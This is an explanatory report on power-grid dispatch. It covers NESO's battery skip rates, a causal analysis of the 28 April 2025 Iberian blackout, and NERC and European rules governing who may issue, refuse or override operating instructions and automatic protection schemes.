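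Before bulk dispatch, an engineer short of time could get 50 MW more quickly from one large unit than from ten small ones. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy after changes brought in* reports that batteries with a higher power rating used to have a higher dispatch rate for this reason. After NESO relaunched the bulk function, the link with size disappeared and price mattered more. This is good evidence that some earlier skips came from engineers' workload, since the relaunch did not change the grid's security needs.

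NESO also assigned more control-room staff to batteries and extended a 15-minute rule for battery instructions to 30 minutes. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* (Dyke, 2026) reports that the overall skip rate fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent that December. Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, says NESO has now made most of the easy improvements.

### The battery owners' complaint

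In 2024, leading battery developers claimed in an open letter that the control room ignored batteries in favour of more expensive gas plants (ESS News, *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*, 2026). In response, NESO promised measures including an updated dispatch algorithm, more staff and a published definition of skips (Energy-Storage.news, *UK ROUNDUP*). Many in the industry also wanted batteries to have the same skip rate as fossil-fuel plants. *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) declined to set targets by technology but committed NESO to publishing the rates and investigating outliers.

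NESO has conceded that skip rates are too high and that its dispatch decisions have lacked transparency, but it maintains that many skips are unavoidable. A unit may be on the wrong side of a full transmission line, change output too slowly or run out of energy too soon. NESO also needs enough generation in the right places beforehand to keep the boundaries between regions secure if both circuits of a double line fail, an event that PJM normally leaves off its contingency list. The method for calculating skip rates also treats each five-minute period separately, while an engineer may accept a higher price now to save money later in the day.

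Batteries behind a full line partly support that last argument. Suppose a battery in Scotland has sold 50 MWh for delivery at 5 p.m., but the lines south are full. NESO pays it not to discharge. The battery still holds the energy, so its owner sells it again for 6 p.m., and NESO pays again. If NESO had cut a wind farm's output at 5 p.m. instead, the battery would have discharged then and had nothing left to sell at 6 p.m. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these repeated payments added £58 million to £98 million to costs in 2025. The paper calls the owners' behaviour rational and blames the incentives.

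By comparison, NESO estimated that energy skips cost £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million a year. Following price order behind constraints may therefore have cost more than departing from it elsewhere. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) reproduced NESO's skip costs exactly but did not check the underlying data showing which units were in merit.

In the autumn of 2026 NESO consulted on options that include turning down generation before storage when a line is at capacity. If NESO adopts this rule, passing over a cheaper battery in those cases would become policy instead of the engineer's decision, as it is today. The main skip rate excludes these cases, and NESO's *Skip Rates Behind Active Thermal Constraints* (2026) sets out a separate method for them.

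### Skips that nobody chose

NESO also commissioned a statistical study of why skips happen. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* rates 25 possible causes. An effect counts as strong if, for example, it changes the skip rate by more than two percentage points.

The study found that the control room's division of units into zones had a strong effect. NESO says it uses these zones, such as North, South, Wind and Battery, to manage workload and to suit the dispatch algorithm. An engineer or program working on one zone can accept an expensive unit while a cheaper one sits unused in another. The study also found strong effects from units that NESO was holding for reserve or frequency response, which the method had wrongly treated as available. The new platform and the older software that advises engineers had moderate effects.

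Individual discretion had only a weak effect on skips, although the link was moderate for engineers with few shifts in the data. Difficult system conditions had no measurable relationship with skips. This only slightly weakens the claim that the remaining skips are mostly responses to grid stress, because the method had already removed the actions that engineers took for system reasons. A model that combined the causes was inconclusive.

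The skip rate is therefore a poor measure of how often engineers override the software. It can include cases where an engineer followed the software's recommendation exactly, and it leaves out cases where an engineer rejected a bad recommendation and chose the cheapest unit instead.

### What a count of overrides can show

CAISO's blocked instructions come closer to a true count of overrides, but even a perfect count would mix good judgement with bad. Let p be the share of instructions that are unsafe, d the share of those that dispatchers block, and f the share of sound instructions that they block by mistake. Then

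override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Two invented control rooms can have the same rate for opposite reasons:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions computed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe instructions | 100 | 10 |
| Unsafe instructions that dispatchers block | 90 | 5 |
| Sound instructions that dispatchers block | 0 | 85 |
| Total blocks | 90 | 90 |

Room A has bad software and excellent dispatchers. Room B has much better software, but its dispatchers miss half of the software's errors and block 85 sound instructions. A falling override count is just as ambiguous, because the software may have improved or dispatchers may have stopped checking it.

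Counts are still useful for locating problems. A cluster of blocks on pumped storage points to a fault in the model, and repeated orders for voltage support point to a missing constraint. A jump after a software update would be worth investigating the same day.

### Records that would separate good overrides from bad

To estimate d and f, an operator would need to record the instruction the software proposed, the data behind it, what the dispatcher did instead, and the reason the dispatcher gave at the time. Engineers could then correct any bad data and run contingency analysis on the rejected instruction. The override was justified if the instruction would have broken a limit, and a mistake if the instruction would have been safe and cheaper over the following hours, though perhaps a reasonable mistake given what the dispatcher could see. Engineers would also have to test a sample of the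 instructions that nobody blocked, since those include the errors dispatchers missed.

CAISO's dispatchers log the reasons for exceptional dispatches, and some of those reasons trigger limits on what the generator's owner can charge. But the annual report gives only the type and number of blocked instructions and contains no tests of what they would have done.

NESO publishes different, more detailed data. Its daily files list the units that were in merit in each five-minute period and the stage at which the method excluded each of the others. The files begin in December 2024 because NESO had not stored all the necessary data before then. NESO withholds data on constraints, citing their sensitivity and market integrity rules, so an outsider can see that the control room passed over a battery but can't check whether the line was full. Most of the engineers' reasons are missing too. NESO probably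 had no recorded reason for each skip, since it compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models to look for one.

NESO took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about 280 an hour, so asking engineers for a reason every time would be impractical. It could instead pick a few hundred skips at random each month, ask the engineers about them within a day, and have someone outside the control room rerun the cases.

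A dispute also arose that June about the records themselves. On the evening of 23 June, during a heatwave, the frequency stayed below NESO's normal lower bound of 49.8 hertz for extended periods but remained within statutory limits. NESO (2026) disclosed allegations that its corporate affairs staff had urged the control room not to take certain stabilising actions, and that the use of "live documents" had left these interventions unrecorded. EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses and found no evidence of direct interference or of instructions to suppress records. The inquiry's remit did not cover whether the grid had been secure.

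The energy regulator Ofgem is separately examining whether the control room's records are sufficient to establish what its staff decided and why, as part of its *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026). Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions on the grid's security by 31 January 2027.

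## The 2025 Iberian blackout: what contingency screening does not cover

Rerunning contingency analysis can show whether an override was justified only if the analysis models the danger the dispatcher was trying to avoid. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power after voltages rose too high, a problem that a check of line flows cannot detect. During the previous half hour, Spanish dispatchers had damped oscillations on the grid by taking steps that also raised its voltage.

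The blackout on 28 April 2025 cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes it as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel found several interacting causes and no single root cause.

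### What the operator had checked

Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, adjusts the market's schedule a day ahead and again in real time. It limits generation that would overload lines and orders power stations to run where they are needed to control voltage. The Spanish government's committee of inquiry, the Comité de Análisis, describes both kinds of adjustment for 28 April.

The N-1 criterion was restricting dispatch as usual that morning. From 10:11, Red Eléctrica limited renewable output in Extremadura because a single failure would have overloaded the grid there. It also tightened limits in Toledo and Ciudad Real to prevent overloads.

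Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten nuclear and gas units across the country to control voltage. One of the two in the south-west broke down the evening before the blackout. Red Eléctrica replaced it for part of the night, but concluded from its security assessments the next morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*.

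Spanish rules allow voltages between 380 and 435 kV on the 400 kV grid. The committee found that voltages stayed in this range until 12:30, apart from brief dips during the oscillations. But Portugal's upper limit is 420 kV, and Red Eléctrica's agreements with distribution companies called for coordinated action above that level. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, classifies that morning's voltages above the normal range as emergency levels.

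Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that the grid was within its limits until 12:03 and that later events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". EPRI, a US research institute, points out that the accounts published by October 2025 did not document which contingency and dynamic analysis tools the control room had or how they performed. The evidence that the grid met the criterion is therefore fairly good for overloads, but for overvoltage it is mostly the operator's own assurance.

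### Why lightly loaded lines raise voltage

A power line produces reactive power whenever it is live, because its conductors act as a capacitor. The current it carries uses up reactive power in the line's reactance. For a line carrying P megawatts at V kilovolts, the net production in MVAr is roughly

Q = BV² − X(P/V)²

where B measures the capacitive effect and X is the reactance. The first term hardly changes with load, while the second grows with the square of the flow. Take a 400-kilovolt line about 200 km long, with B = 0.0008 siemens and X = 60 ohms:

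| Arrangement | Net reactive power |
|---|---|
| One line carrying 1,000 MW | Uses 247 MVAr |
| One line carrying 800 MW | Uses 112 MVAr |
| Two such lines sharing 1,000 MW | Produce 69 MVAr |

Connecting the second line halves the load on the first, but leaves the grid with 316 MVAr more reactive power. The resulting rise in voltage is approximately

ΔV ≈ V × ΔQ / S

where S is the short-circuit level, a measure of how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage at that point. If S is 10,000 MVA, the second line raises the voltage by about 13 kV.

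Operators need equipment that can absorb surplus reactive power. Spain relied heavily on shunt reactors, coils that dispatchers switch fully on or off by hand. Nuclear, coal, gas and hydro plants also had to adjust how much reactive power they absorbed as the voltage changed.

Wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt. If it reduces its output from 500 to 300 MW, it absorbs about 40 MVAr less, even if the voltage is already too high. The committee saw this pattern on the morning of the blackout. Solar output fell between 10:30 and 11:10, probably because prices had turned negative, and voltages rose.

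### Damping the oscillations

Generators across continental Europe turn in step, held together by the lines between them. After a disturbance, groups of generators can swing against each other and send power back and forth. The size of a swing after t seconds is

A(t) = A₀ e^(−2πζft)

where f is the frequency of the oscillation and ζ is the damping ratio. With f = 0.2 hertz and a damping ratio of 5 per cent, the swings halve in 11 seconds. With a ratio of 0.5 per cent they take almost two minutes, and with a negative ratio they grow until equipment disconnects. An oscillation in December 2016 caused parts of the European grid to lose synchronism, so the Spanish dispatchers had good reason to act quickly.

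| Time | On the grid | What the dispatchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:03–11:25 | Two small oscillations at 0.2 hertz | Connected three 400-kilovolt circuits |
| 12:03–12:07 | Oscillation at 0.6 hertz; voltage at Almaraz swings by 31 kV | Disconnected four reactors, connected five circuits and cut scheduled exports to France by 800 MW |
| 12:11 | Oscillation has ended | Fixed the flow on the direct-current link to France at 1,000 MW |
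| 12:16–12:22 | The 0.6 hertz oscillation returns, followed by a larger one at 0.2 hertz | Cut exports to France again, agreed a cut to Portugal for 12:30, connected another circuit and disconnected more reactors |
| 12:24–12:28 | Voltage climbs | Disconnected two more reactors and connected another circuit, then connected five reactors |

Putting more circuits into service strengthens the connection between the regions, and reducing exports puts less strain on it. The direct-current link had been imitating an ordinary line, and switching it to a fixed flow improves damping. Most of these steps came from a protocol that Spain and France had agreed in advance. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the steps damped the oscillations.

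EPRI is more sceptical because the oscillations kept returning. It estimated damping ratios close to zero during the main episodes and argues that the steps reduced the oscillations without addressing their cause. The committee found that the output of one solar plant in Badajoz swung by about 70 per cent at 12:03, while nearby solar plants produced steadily. If that plant was driving the oscillation, disconnecting it might have worked better than strengthening the grid around it. The plant could also have been reacting to an oscillation that began elsewhere, and dispatchers had only minutes to determine which was happening.

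The protocol steps all tended to raise the voltage. The extra circuits produced reactive power and reduced the load on the others. Lower exports required less generation, so the lines from the south carried less power, and plants at a fixed power factor absorbed less reactive power. Dispatchers had also disconnected eight reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings. By 12:28 they had reconnected three of those and connected two others.

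Connecting more circuits and reducing exports generally lowers line loadings, so both steps would have looked like improvements in a flow check. An automated dispatcher that checked only thermal limits could therefore have taken the same steps and reported a safer grid after each one. The steps may still have been right, because an undamped oscillation was the more immediate danger. But checking their effect on voltage would have shown how much capacity to absorb reactive power the grid needed once the oscillations stopped.

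A conventional power station with voltage control and a stabiliser could have helped with both dangers. At 12:26, Red Eléctrica confirmed an order for the gas plant in the south that could start soonest, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start. EPRI asks why the public accounts do not discuss starting hydro plants, which other operators often use for damping.

### Ninety seconds

At 12:30 voltages on the 400-kilovolt grid were between 410 and 420 kV and falling. At 12:32:00 they began to rise almost everywhere. At the Olmedilla substation the voltage went from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds, while exports to France fell by about 1,000 MW.

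Part of the fall came from wind and solar plants reducing their output. Red Eléctrica told the committee that the reduced exports to Portugal, which it had agreed as a damping measure, were taking effect then. If Red Eléctrica is right, an instruction meant to stop an oscillation was still pushing the voltage up ten minutes after the oscillation had ended.

About 525 MW of small generation also disconnected during that minute. Red Eléctrica attributes 317 MW of this to units below 1 MW, many of which it cannot observe directly. The larger losses followed:

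| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:18 | Voltage passes the level that plants must withstand |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
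| 12:33:20–12:33:22 | Automatic schemes cut off customers in six steps |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

High voltage can break down insulation and destroy electronics, so generators have protection that disconnects them. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that the rules allowed generators to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. Since the grid could operate at up to 435 kV, the margin between the highest operating voltage and disconnection was at most 5 kV.

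The Granada transformer, which several plants shared, tripped because of overvoltage on their 220 kV side when the 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV. Such transformers keep the two sides in proportion by changing taps on their windings, which takes time. EPRI thinks the voltage on the 400 kV side most likely rose too fast for the taps to follow. The voltage on the plants' side could then be too high while the voltage on the operator's side was well within its limits.

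The disconnected plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr. At a point with a short-circuit level of 10,000 MVA, losing that absorption raises the voltage by 6.6 kV, not counting the effect of lighter line flows. The next plants to disconnect were therefore exposed to a higher voltage than the first. Reactors could have absorbed the surplus, but only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and dispatchers could not switch in the rest by hand quickly enough.

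When frequency fell, the automatic schemes disconnected customers. This corrects a shortage of generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which EPRI says may have made the overvoltage worse.

### What each kind of check would have shown

The linear model used for dispatch leaves out voltage, so it can represent the Granada trip only as the loss of 355 MW, much less than the output of a large nuclear reactor. Frequency recovered within about three seconds, so by that standard the grid coped well.

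Steady-state voltage analysis solves the full power flow equations for the grid after a change has settled. It would have shown voltages rising as dispatchers added circuits or reduced exports, if the model kept wind and solar plants at a fixed power factor. Whether it flagged those voltages as unsafe would also have depended on the limit used. According to Red Eléctrica, voltages shortly after the Granada trip were above 430 kV but still below 435 kV. The analysis would have flagged them under the Portuguese limit but not the Spanish one.

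A better test would compare the voltage at each plant with the level at which its protection disconnects it. The operator would need the actual protection settings and a model of the shared transformers. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid, so an analysis that assumed the required settings could have missed the first trips.

Dynamic simulation follows the grid through time by solving

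dx/dt = f(x, V), with 0 = g(x, V)

Here x contains quantities that take time to change, such as generator speeds, controller outputs and tap positions, and V contains the voltages. Steady-state analysis sets dx/dt to zero and finds only the end point. The simulation also calculates the path to it, so it can show a relay disconnecting a plant before a slower controller can lower the voltage.

| Danger | Linear flow check | Steady-state voltage analysis | Dynamic simulation |
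|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High voltage after a line is connected | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voltage rising faster than taps can follow | No | No | Yes |
| Poorly damped oscillation | No | No | Yes |
| Cascade of overvoltage trips | No | Partly, if settings are known | Yes, if settings and delays are known |

Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025 Informe del Operador del Sistema* includes a simulation that tests whether fixing the flow on the direct-current link caused the grid to collapse. In the simulation, the link started in its usual mode and switched to a fixed flow by itself after three seconds. More than 12,000 MW of generation still disconnected within five seconds, and the grid still collapsed. This suggests that the link's mode was not decisive, although Red Eléctrica has an interest in the answer and the result depends on how accurately the simulation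 models the plants.

These checks also affect how to judge the claim that events went beyond N-1. Red Eléctrica counts a series of separate losses. But if the Granada trip raised the voltage enough to disconnect the plants in Badajoz, one modest failure started a cascade, which the N-1 criterion is supposed to prevent. The voltage was already rising before the Granada trip, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel did not know why the Badajoz plants tripped when it published its facts in October 2025. The grid probably met the criterion for line overloads and lost generation, but by 12:32 it probably no longer met it for overvoltage.

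### Who was responsible

The government committee concluded that the grid had too little dynamic voltage control. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the committee assigned much of the responsibility to the operator, Red Eléctrica, for choosing the wrong mix of generation. EPRI adds that Red Eléctrica had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units than on any other day in 2025. There had also been warnings on 22 April, when voltage swings disconnected ten railway substations and a refinery, according to a study by Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren for Endesa and Iberdrola.

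Red Eléctrica replies that it assumed in its planning that every plant would meet its legal obligations. It blames conventional plants that did not control voltage as required, and others that disconnected improperly. The expert panel partly supports this, finding that some conventional generators did not absorb the required reactive power. But the rule required them to comply only 75 per cent of the time, did not specify how fast they should respond, and carried no financial consequence for falling short. An operator that can measure what plants deliver should not assume in its planning that they all comply.

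Renewable plants had been technically able to control voltage for years, but according to the committee, the rules neither required nor allowed it. EPRI calls this very unusual, since almost all grids with a large share of renewables dropped such rules ten to twenty years ago. Red Eléctrica proposed a revision in July 2021. The regulator approved one in June 2025, after pilot projects (CNMC, *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico*, 2026).

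ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to assign liability. On the evidence so far, Red Eléctrica had fewer tools under the rules than other operators have, but it could have compensated by running more conventional plants. That would have cost money on a day when power was almost free, and the morning's assessments had not shown a need for it.

### What Spain has changed

The revised procedure lets wind and solar plants volunteer to follow voltage targets in real time. But in September 2025, Red Eléctrica told CNMC, the regulator, that these plants were still not controlling voltage continuously and that rapid voltage changes had appeared again. The voltages were within limits, but the speed of the changes could have disconnected several plants at once.

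CNMC approved temporary measures in October and replaced them in January 2026 with changes that it must review within a year. Red Eléctrica must now resolve security problems in the schedule before intraday trading begins, which gives it more time for analysis. More plants must also change their output gradually. If a solar farm reduces its output by 200 MW over several minutes instead of a few seconds, dispatchers and conventional generators have time to absorb the reactive power it releases.

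In July 2025 the government added reactors and synchronous condensers to the plan for the transmission grid. Synchronous condensers are spinning machines that supply or absorb reactive power without generating electricity, so they can hold the voltage steady even when few power stations are running. In November 2025 a decree required Red Eléctrica to review stabilisers, the response to fast voltage changes, and the monitoring needed to investigate incidents.

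Digital Substation reports that the expert panel also recommended automatic detection of oscillations. Europe's existing incident classification scale would have given little warning. None of the oscillations before the blackout met its criteria, and neither did the overvoltage in Spain, according to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026). The scale counts a voltage more than 10 per cent above nominal only if it lasts over 30 seconds, and the overvoltage in Spain lasted 16.

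## The rules on who may give, refuse or override an instruction

Spanish dispatchers gave a series of orders in the half hour before the Iberian blackout. Rules written in advance determine who may give such orders and what recipients may do if they think an order is wrong. In North America, a power station's staff may refuse an order that would damage their equipment, so they do their own safety check.

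### The chain of command in North America

NERC assigns duties by role, and one organisation can hold several roles. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area, as MISO did in 2003. A transmission operator runs the lines in its own area, and a balancing authority keeps supply equal to demand. Generator operators run power stations, and distribution providers deliver power to customers.

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001) requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to maintain reliability by acting themselves or by giving "operating instructions" to others. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) places a similar duty on reliability coordinators.

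| Who gives the instruction | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers |
| Transmission operator | Balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers |
| Balancing authority | Transmission operators, generator operators, distribution providers |

These instructions are always binding, even outside emergencies. The duty to act doesn't depend on what the dispatch software has computed, so a dispatcher with good reason to think its output would endanger the grid has to block or replace it.

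Transmission operators and balancing authorities can give each other orders, and these may conflict. For example, a balancing authority may want more output from a power station while the transmission operator wants less because a line is overloaded. TOP-001 does not give either priority, but the reliability coordinator can resolve the conflict by instructing both.

A transmission operator must help another in the same coordinator's area on request if it can, but only after the requesting operator has carried out its own comparable emergency procedures. A utility therefore doesn't have to cut off its customers to help a neighbour that has not yet cut off its own. When two organisations have different limits for the same equipment, the transmission operator must use the stricter one. That rule would have settled the 2003 disagreement over the rating of the Sammis-Star line.

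It is less clear whether these rules cover the signals that software sends every five minutes. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2015) approved a definition of an operating instruction as a "command by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state or output of equipment. A signal might meet this definition if a dispatcher approved the solution it came from, but a signal that no person reviewed fits it less well.

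Daniel Duff of the generating company Liberty Electric Power raised a related problem in comments collected by NERC (2014). When a dispatcher releases a unit because its power is too expensive, the owner may choose to keep running. But if the dispatcher released it for a reliability reason the owner doesn't know about, continuing to run could break the rules. Duff wanted the duty to comply to apply only to instructions identified as operating instructions, but version 6 of TOP-001 does not contain that condition.

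### An order that would damage a turbine

A recipient may refuse an operating instruction if it is physically impossible to carry out, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It may not refuse because it would lose money. For example, a station may refuse to raise its output if its fuel pump is broken or if it has reached the limit in its emissions permit.

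Suppose a line is above its emergency rating, and the dispatcher has 15 minutes to correct this. The dispatcher telephones a station producing 200 MW and orders it to produce 300 MW. The staff raise output by 10 MW a minute. After six minutes, at 260 MW, the turbine's vibration reaches the level at which the manufacturer's manual requires them to stop. They may refuse the remaining 40 MW, but they must tell the dispatcher that they can't comply.

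TOP-001 sets no deadline in minutes for this call, but a short delay can matter. If another generator needs eight minutes to supply the missing 40 MW, an immediate call means the power is replaced after 14 minutes. Three minutes of discussion among the staff before the call would extend that to 17 minutes, and the dispatcher may have to cut off customers.

An auditor can later ask the station for a copy of the requirement that justified the refusal. This discourages excuses, but it also makes it harder to justify a refusal when the danger isn't already written down. For example, an experienced engineer may hear that something is wrong with a turbine before any reading passes a limit in the manual. Owners could address this by adding a written rule that staff must stop raising output when they notice a vibration they can't explain.

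The standard does not ask the staff to weigh the damage against the needs of the grid. If they did, they would compare

q × D with R

where q is the probability of damage, D is its cost and R is the cost to everyone else if they refuse. With a 2 per cent chance of $10 million in damage, qD is $200,000. If another generator can replace the 40 MW for $5,000, the staff should refuse. If refusing means that customers go without 40 MW for an hour, and each megawatt-hour not supplied costs them $10,000, R is $400,000 and complying is the better choice.

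The staff know much more about q and D than the dispatcher does, but the dispatcher knows more about R. A fixed limit is therefore a sensible rule when they have no time to share what they know. The rule still allows a short conversation, in which the staff could say how long the turbine can safely stay at 260 MW and the dispatcher could say whether customers are about to lose power.

The staff's check is meant to protect the station, and it protects the grid only incidentally. In August 2022, AEMO's faulty software sent wind and solar farms instructions to produce less. The farms could do this without harming their equipment, so their staff would have had no equipment-related reason to refuse, even under the North American rules.

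### Repeating an order back

NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (2017) requires a person who receives a spoken order from a dispatcher to repeat it. The dispatcher must then confirm that the repetition is correct or give the order again, and must take another action if the recipient does not reply or does not understand.

The recipient need not repeat the instruction word for word, and a paraphrase can be more useful. Suppose a dispatcher tells a station producing 400 MW to reduce its output by 150 MW, and the staff hear "to 150 MW". If they reply that they are going down to 150 MW, the dispatcher will notice that they should be going down to 250 MW.

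In an emergency, NERC treats every failure to repeat an order as a violation. At other times, it checks whether staff have had the required training and whether the operator reviews their communication at least once a year and corrects problems. Operators remain responsible for tasks they delegate. For example, some companies that own lines in PJM's region carry out operating tasks for PJM, and if one of them fails to repeat an order, FERC holds PJM responsible.

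One industry commenter told NERC (2013) that having to repeat an order could make an already fragile situation worse. That risk seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit, since repeating an order takes seconds and a wrong action can take minutes to undo. A yearly review could test this by counting how often repeating an order revealed an error.

FERC links the repeat-back rule to the 2003 blackout task force, which recommended stricter communication protocols. But repeating a message back only catches mishearing, and FirstEnergy's dispatchers didn't believe their neighbours' warnings even though they heard them correctly.

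The rule also covers only spoken orders from one person to another. A dispatcher who sends the same order to many recipients at once in an emergency has to verify only that at least one received it, even if the order was meant for forty power stations.

### Who may work as a dispatcher

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires anyone in charge of a real-time position at a reliability coordinator, transmission operator or balancing authority to hold a valid certificate. For transmission operators, the certificate covers five areas, including emergency operations, protection and voltage. Someone without a valid certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified dispatcher at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility for it.

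Several companies wanted an exception for emergencies in which staff are moving to a backup control centre. According to NERC (2010), the drafting team refused because companies could use it when it was not justified. The team expected auditors to take abnormal conditions into account.

The certification rule does not cover power station staff, although they can refuse orders. Dahlgren, a specialist at the plant contractor NAES, says that since April 2021 a separate standard has required training on protection systems for staff who control a generator and can receive operating instructions. They may still know little about the wider grid, which is another reason to base their right to refuse on the condition of their own equipment.

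TOP-001 also requires operators to give their dispatchers the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control tools. A similar rule might have helped at AEMO, where dispatchers had to work out for themselves that a software update had caused the errors. The rule would have applied only if AEMO treated an update that was supposed to change nothing as maintenance.

### The European guideline

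The European Commission's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation gives system operators similar duties but treats refusals differently. When an operator takes a remedial action, such as changing a power station's output or switching a line, affected power stations and distribution companies "shall execute the instructions". The article containing this requirement lists no grounds for refusal, although national rules or connection agreements may.

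Objections are supposed to come before the order. While the grid is within its limits, the operator must assess the effects of an action together with the power stations and distribution companies it affects, and these companies and stations must provide the information needed. The staff in the turbine example would therefore ideally report the vibration limit before anyone gave the order. In an emergency, the operator has to coordinate with them only as far as possible.

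Operators must also assess effects on their neighbours and give them the results. They must consider each possible action's cost, its effectiveness and the risk that it will fail, for example by causing a short circuit when someone switches a line. If several suitable actions would keep the grid within its limits, operators should prefer the one that leaves the most capacity for trade between countries.

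Each operator classifies contingencies as ordinary, exceptional or out-of-range. It must add an exceptional contingency to its list when weather or operating conditions make it much more likely, or when its impact would be high. PJM's "conservative operations" serve a similar purpose. The guideline requires contingency analysis every 15 minutes, twice as often as NERC's minimum. It sets no fixed time for returning to the N-1 criterion, but operators must do so as soon as possible. The criterion does not apply while they prepare and carry out the necessary actions.

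A special provision in the guideline lets the Spanish operator count voltages of up to 1.0875 times the nominal value as normal if it requires power stations to stay connected at that level indefinitely. On a 400-kilovolt grid this is 435 kV, a voltage at which some Spanish plants were allowed to disconnect. That is hard to reconcile with another duty in the guideline, to set limits so that normal voltages do not cause plants to disconnect.

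A regional centre can recommend actions to several national operators, and the operators can refuse. The guideline requires the centre to report each year how often operators refused and why. Coreso announced in *Publication of the monitoring reports for Central SOR and SWE SOR* (2026) that it had sent its reports for 2025 to regulators. A count of refusals has the same weakness as a count of overrides, but the reasons could show whether the recommendations tend to miss a particular local problem.

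### Whether people can use their authority

Dispatchers who have the authority to cut off customers may not use it when they should. In 2003 FirstEnergy's dispatchers could have cut off customers to prevent the wider blackout, but they didn't know how much danger the grid was in. Even dispatchers who know about the danger may hesitate, because everyone can see the outage they cause, but they can't prove that it prevented a blackout. If they wait and the grid recovers, nobody asks why they took the risk. The duty to act partly corrects this by making inaction a possible violation as well, although a regulator will probably notice inaction only if something goes wrong.

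Workload is another limit. Britain's control room took about 280 balancing actions an hour in June 2026. If each required a 30-second telephone call in which the recipient repeated the instruction, the calls would take 140 minutes of staff time every hour, not counting time spent checking whether the instructions were safe. Electronic instructions save that time, but they remove the conversation in which a recipient might object. In 2019, PJM's dispatchers had about three minutes for checking, which was enough to notice a strange total or price but not to examine the instructions for hundreds of generators.

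None of this measures how often dispatchers stop an unsafe instruction when they have the chance. Operators could measure that in a simulator. If 40 dispatchers each received five unsafe instructions among many sound ones, and they caught 80 per cent of the 200 unsafe instructions, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because results from the same person are related. Repeating the test with one minute for each decision instead of three would show how much the time limit affects the share they catch.

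### Devices that act without a person

Some dangers develop too quickly for any dispatcher to respond. A protective relay measures current and voltage and disconnects a line or generator when they indicate a fault. Automatic load shedding disconnects groups of customers as frequency or voltage falls, as it did in Spain and Portugal. Remedial action schemes, known in Europe as special protection schemes, also act without waiting for a dispatcher.

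People decide in advance how these devices will act by choosing their settings. A relay must disconnect a line during a short circuit but leave it in service when it is only carrying a heavy load. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* concerns a relay's ability to tell the two apart, which the relay on the Sammis-Star line lacked in 2003.

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out how a scheme gets approval. The owner gives the reliability coordinator a description of the events that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes, its logic and settings, and the studies behind it. The coordinator has four months to review this, unless the two agree on another schedule, and the owner must resolve any reliability problems before putting the scheme into service. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer partly because it has a wide view of the grid and is less likely to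 have a stake in the scheme.

The three-node grid shows what the reviewers look for. Suppose the generator at A produces all 150 MW, and a scheme reduces its output by 30 MW whenever line A-C fails:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| A-C fails and the scheme works | The other path carries 120 MW, its emergency rating |
| A-C fails and the scheme does not act | The other path carries 150 MW and may trip |
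| The scheme acts by mistake | All lines are in service, but the grid is short of 30 MW |

The owner must show that the grid can withstand both kinds of malfunction, unless the coordinator finds that the scheme's failure could not cause wider problems. If one faulty component triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable and within its limits. If one component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements. In the triangle, the owner would probably need two separate devices to detect the loss of A-C and two ways to reduce the generator's output. PJM relies on this redundancy when it treats a scheme's failure as a second contingency.

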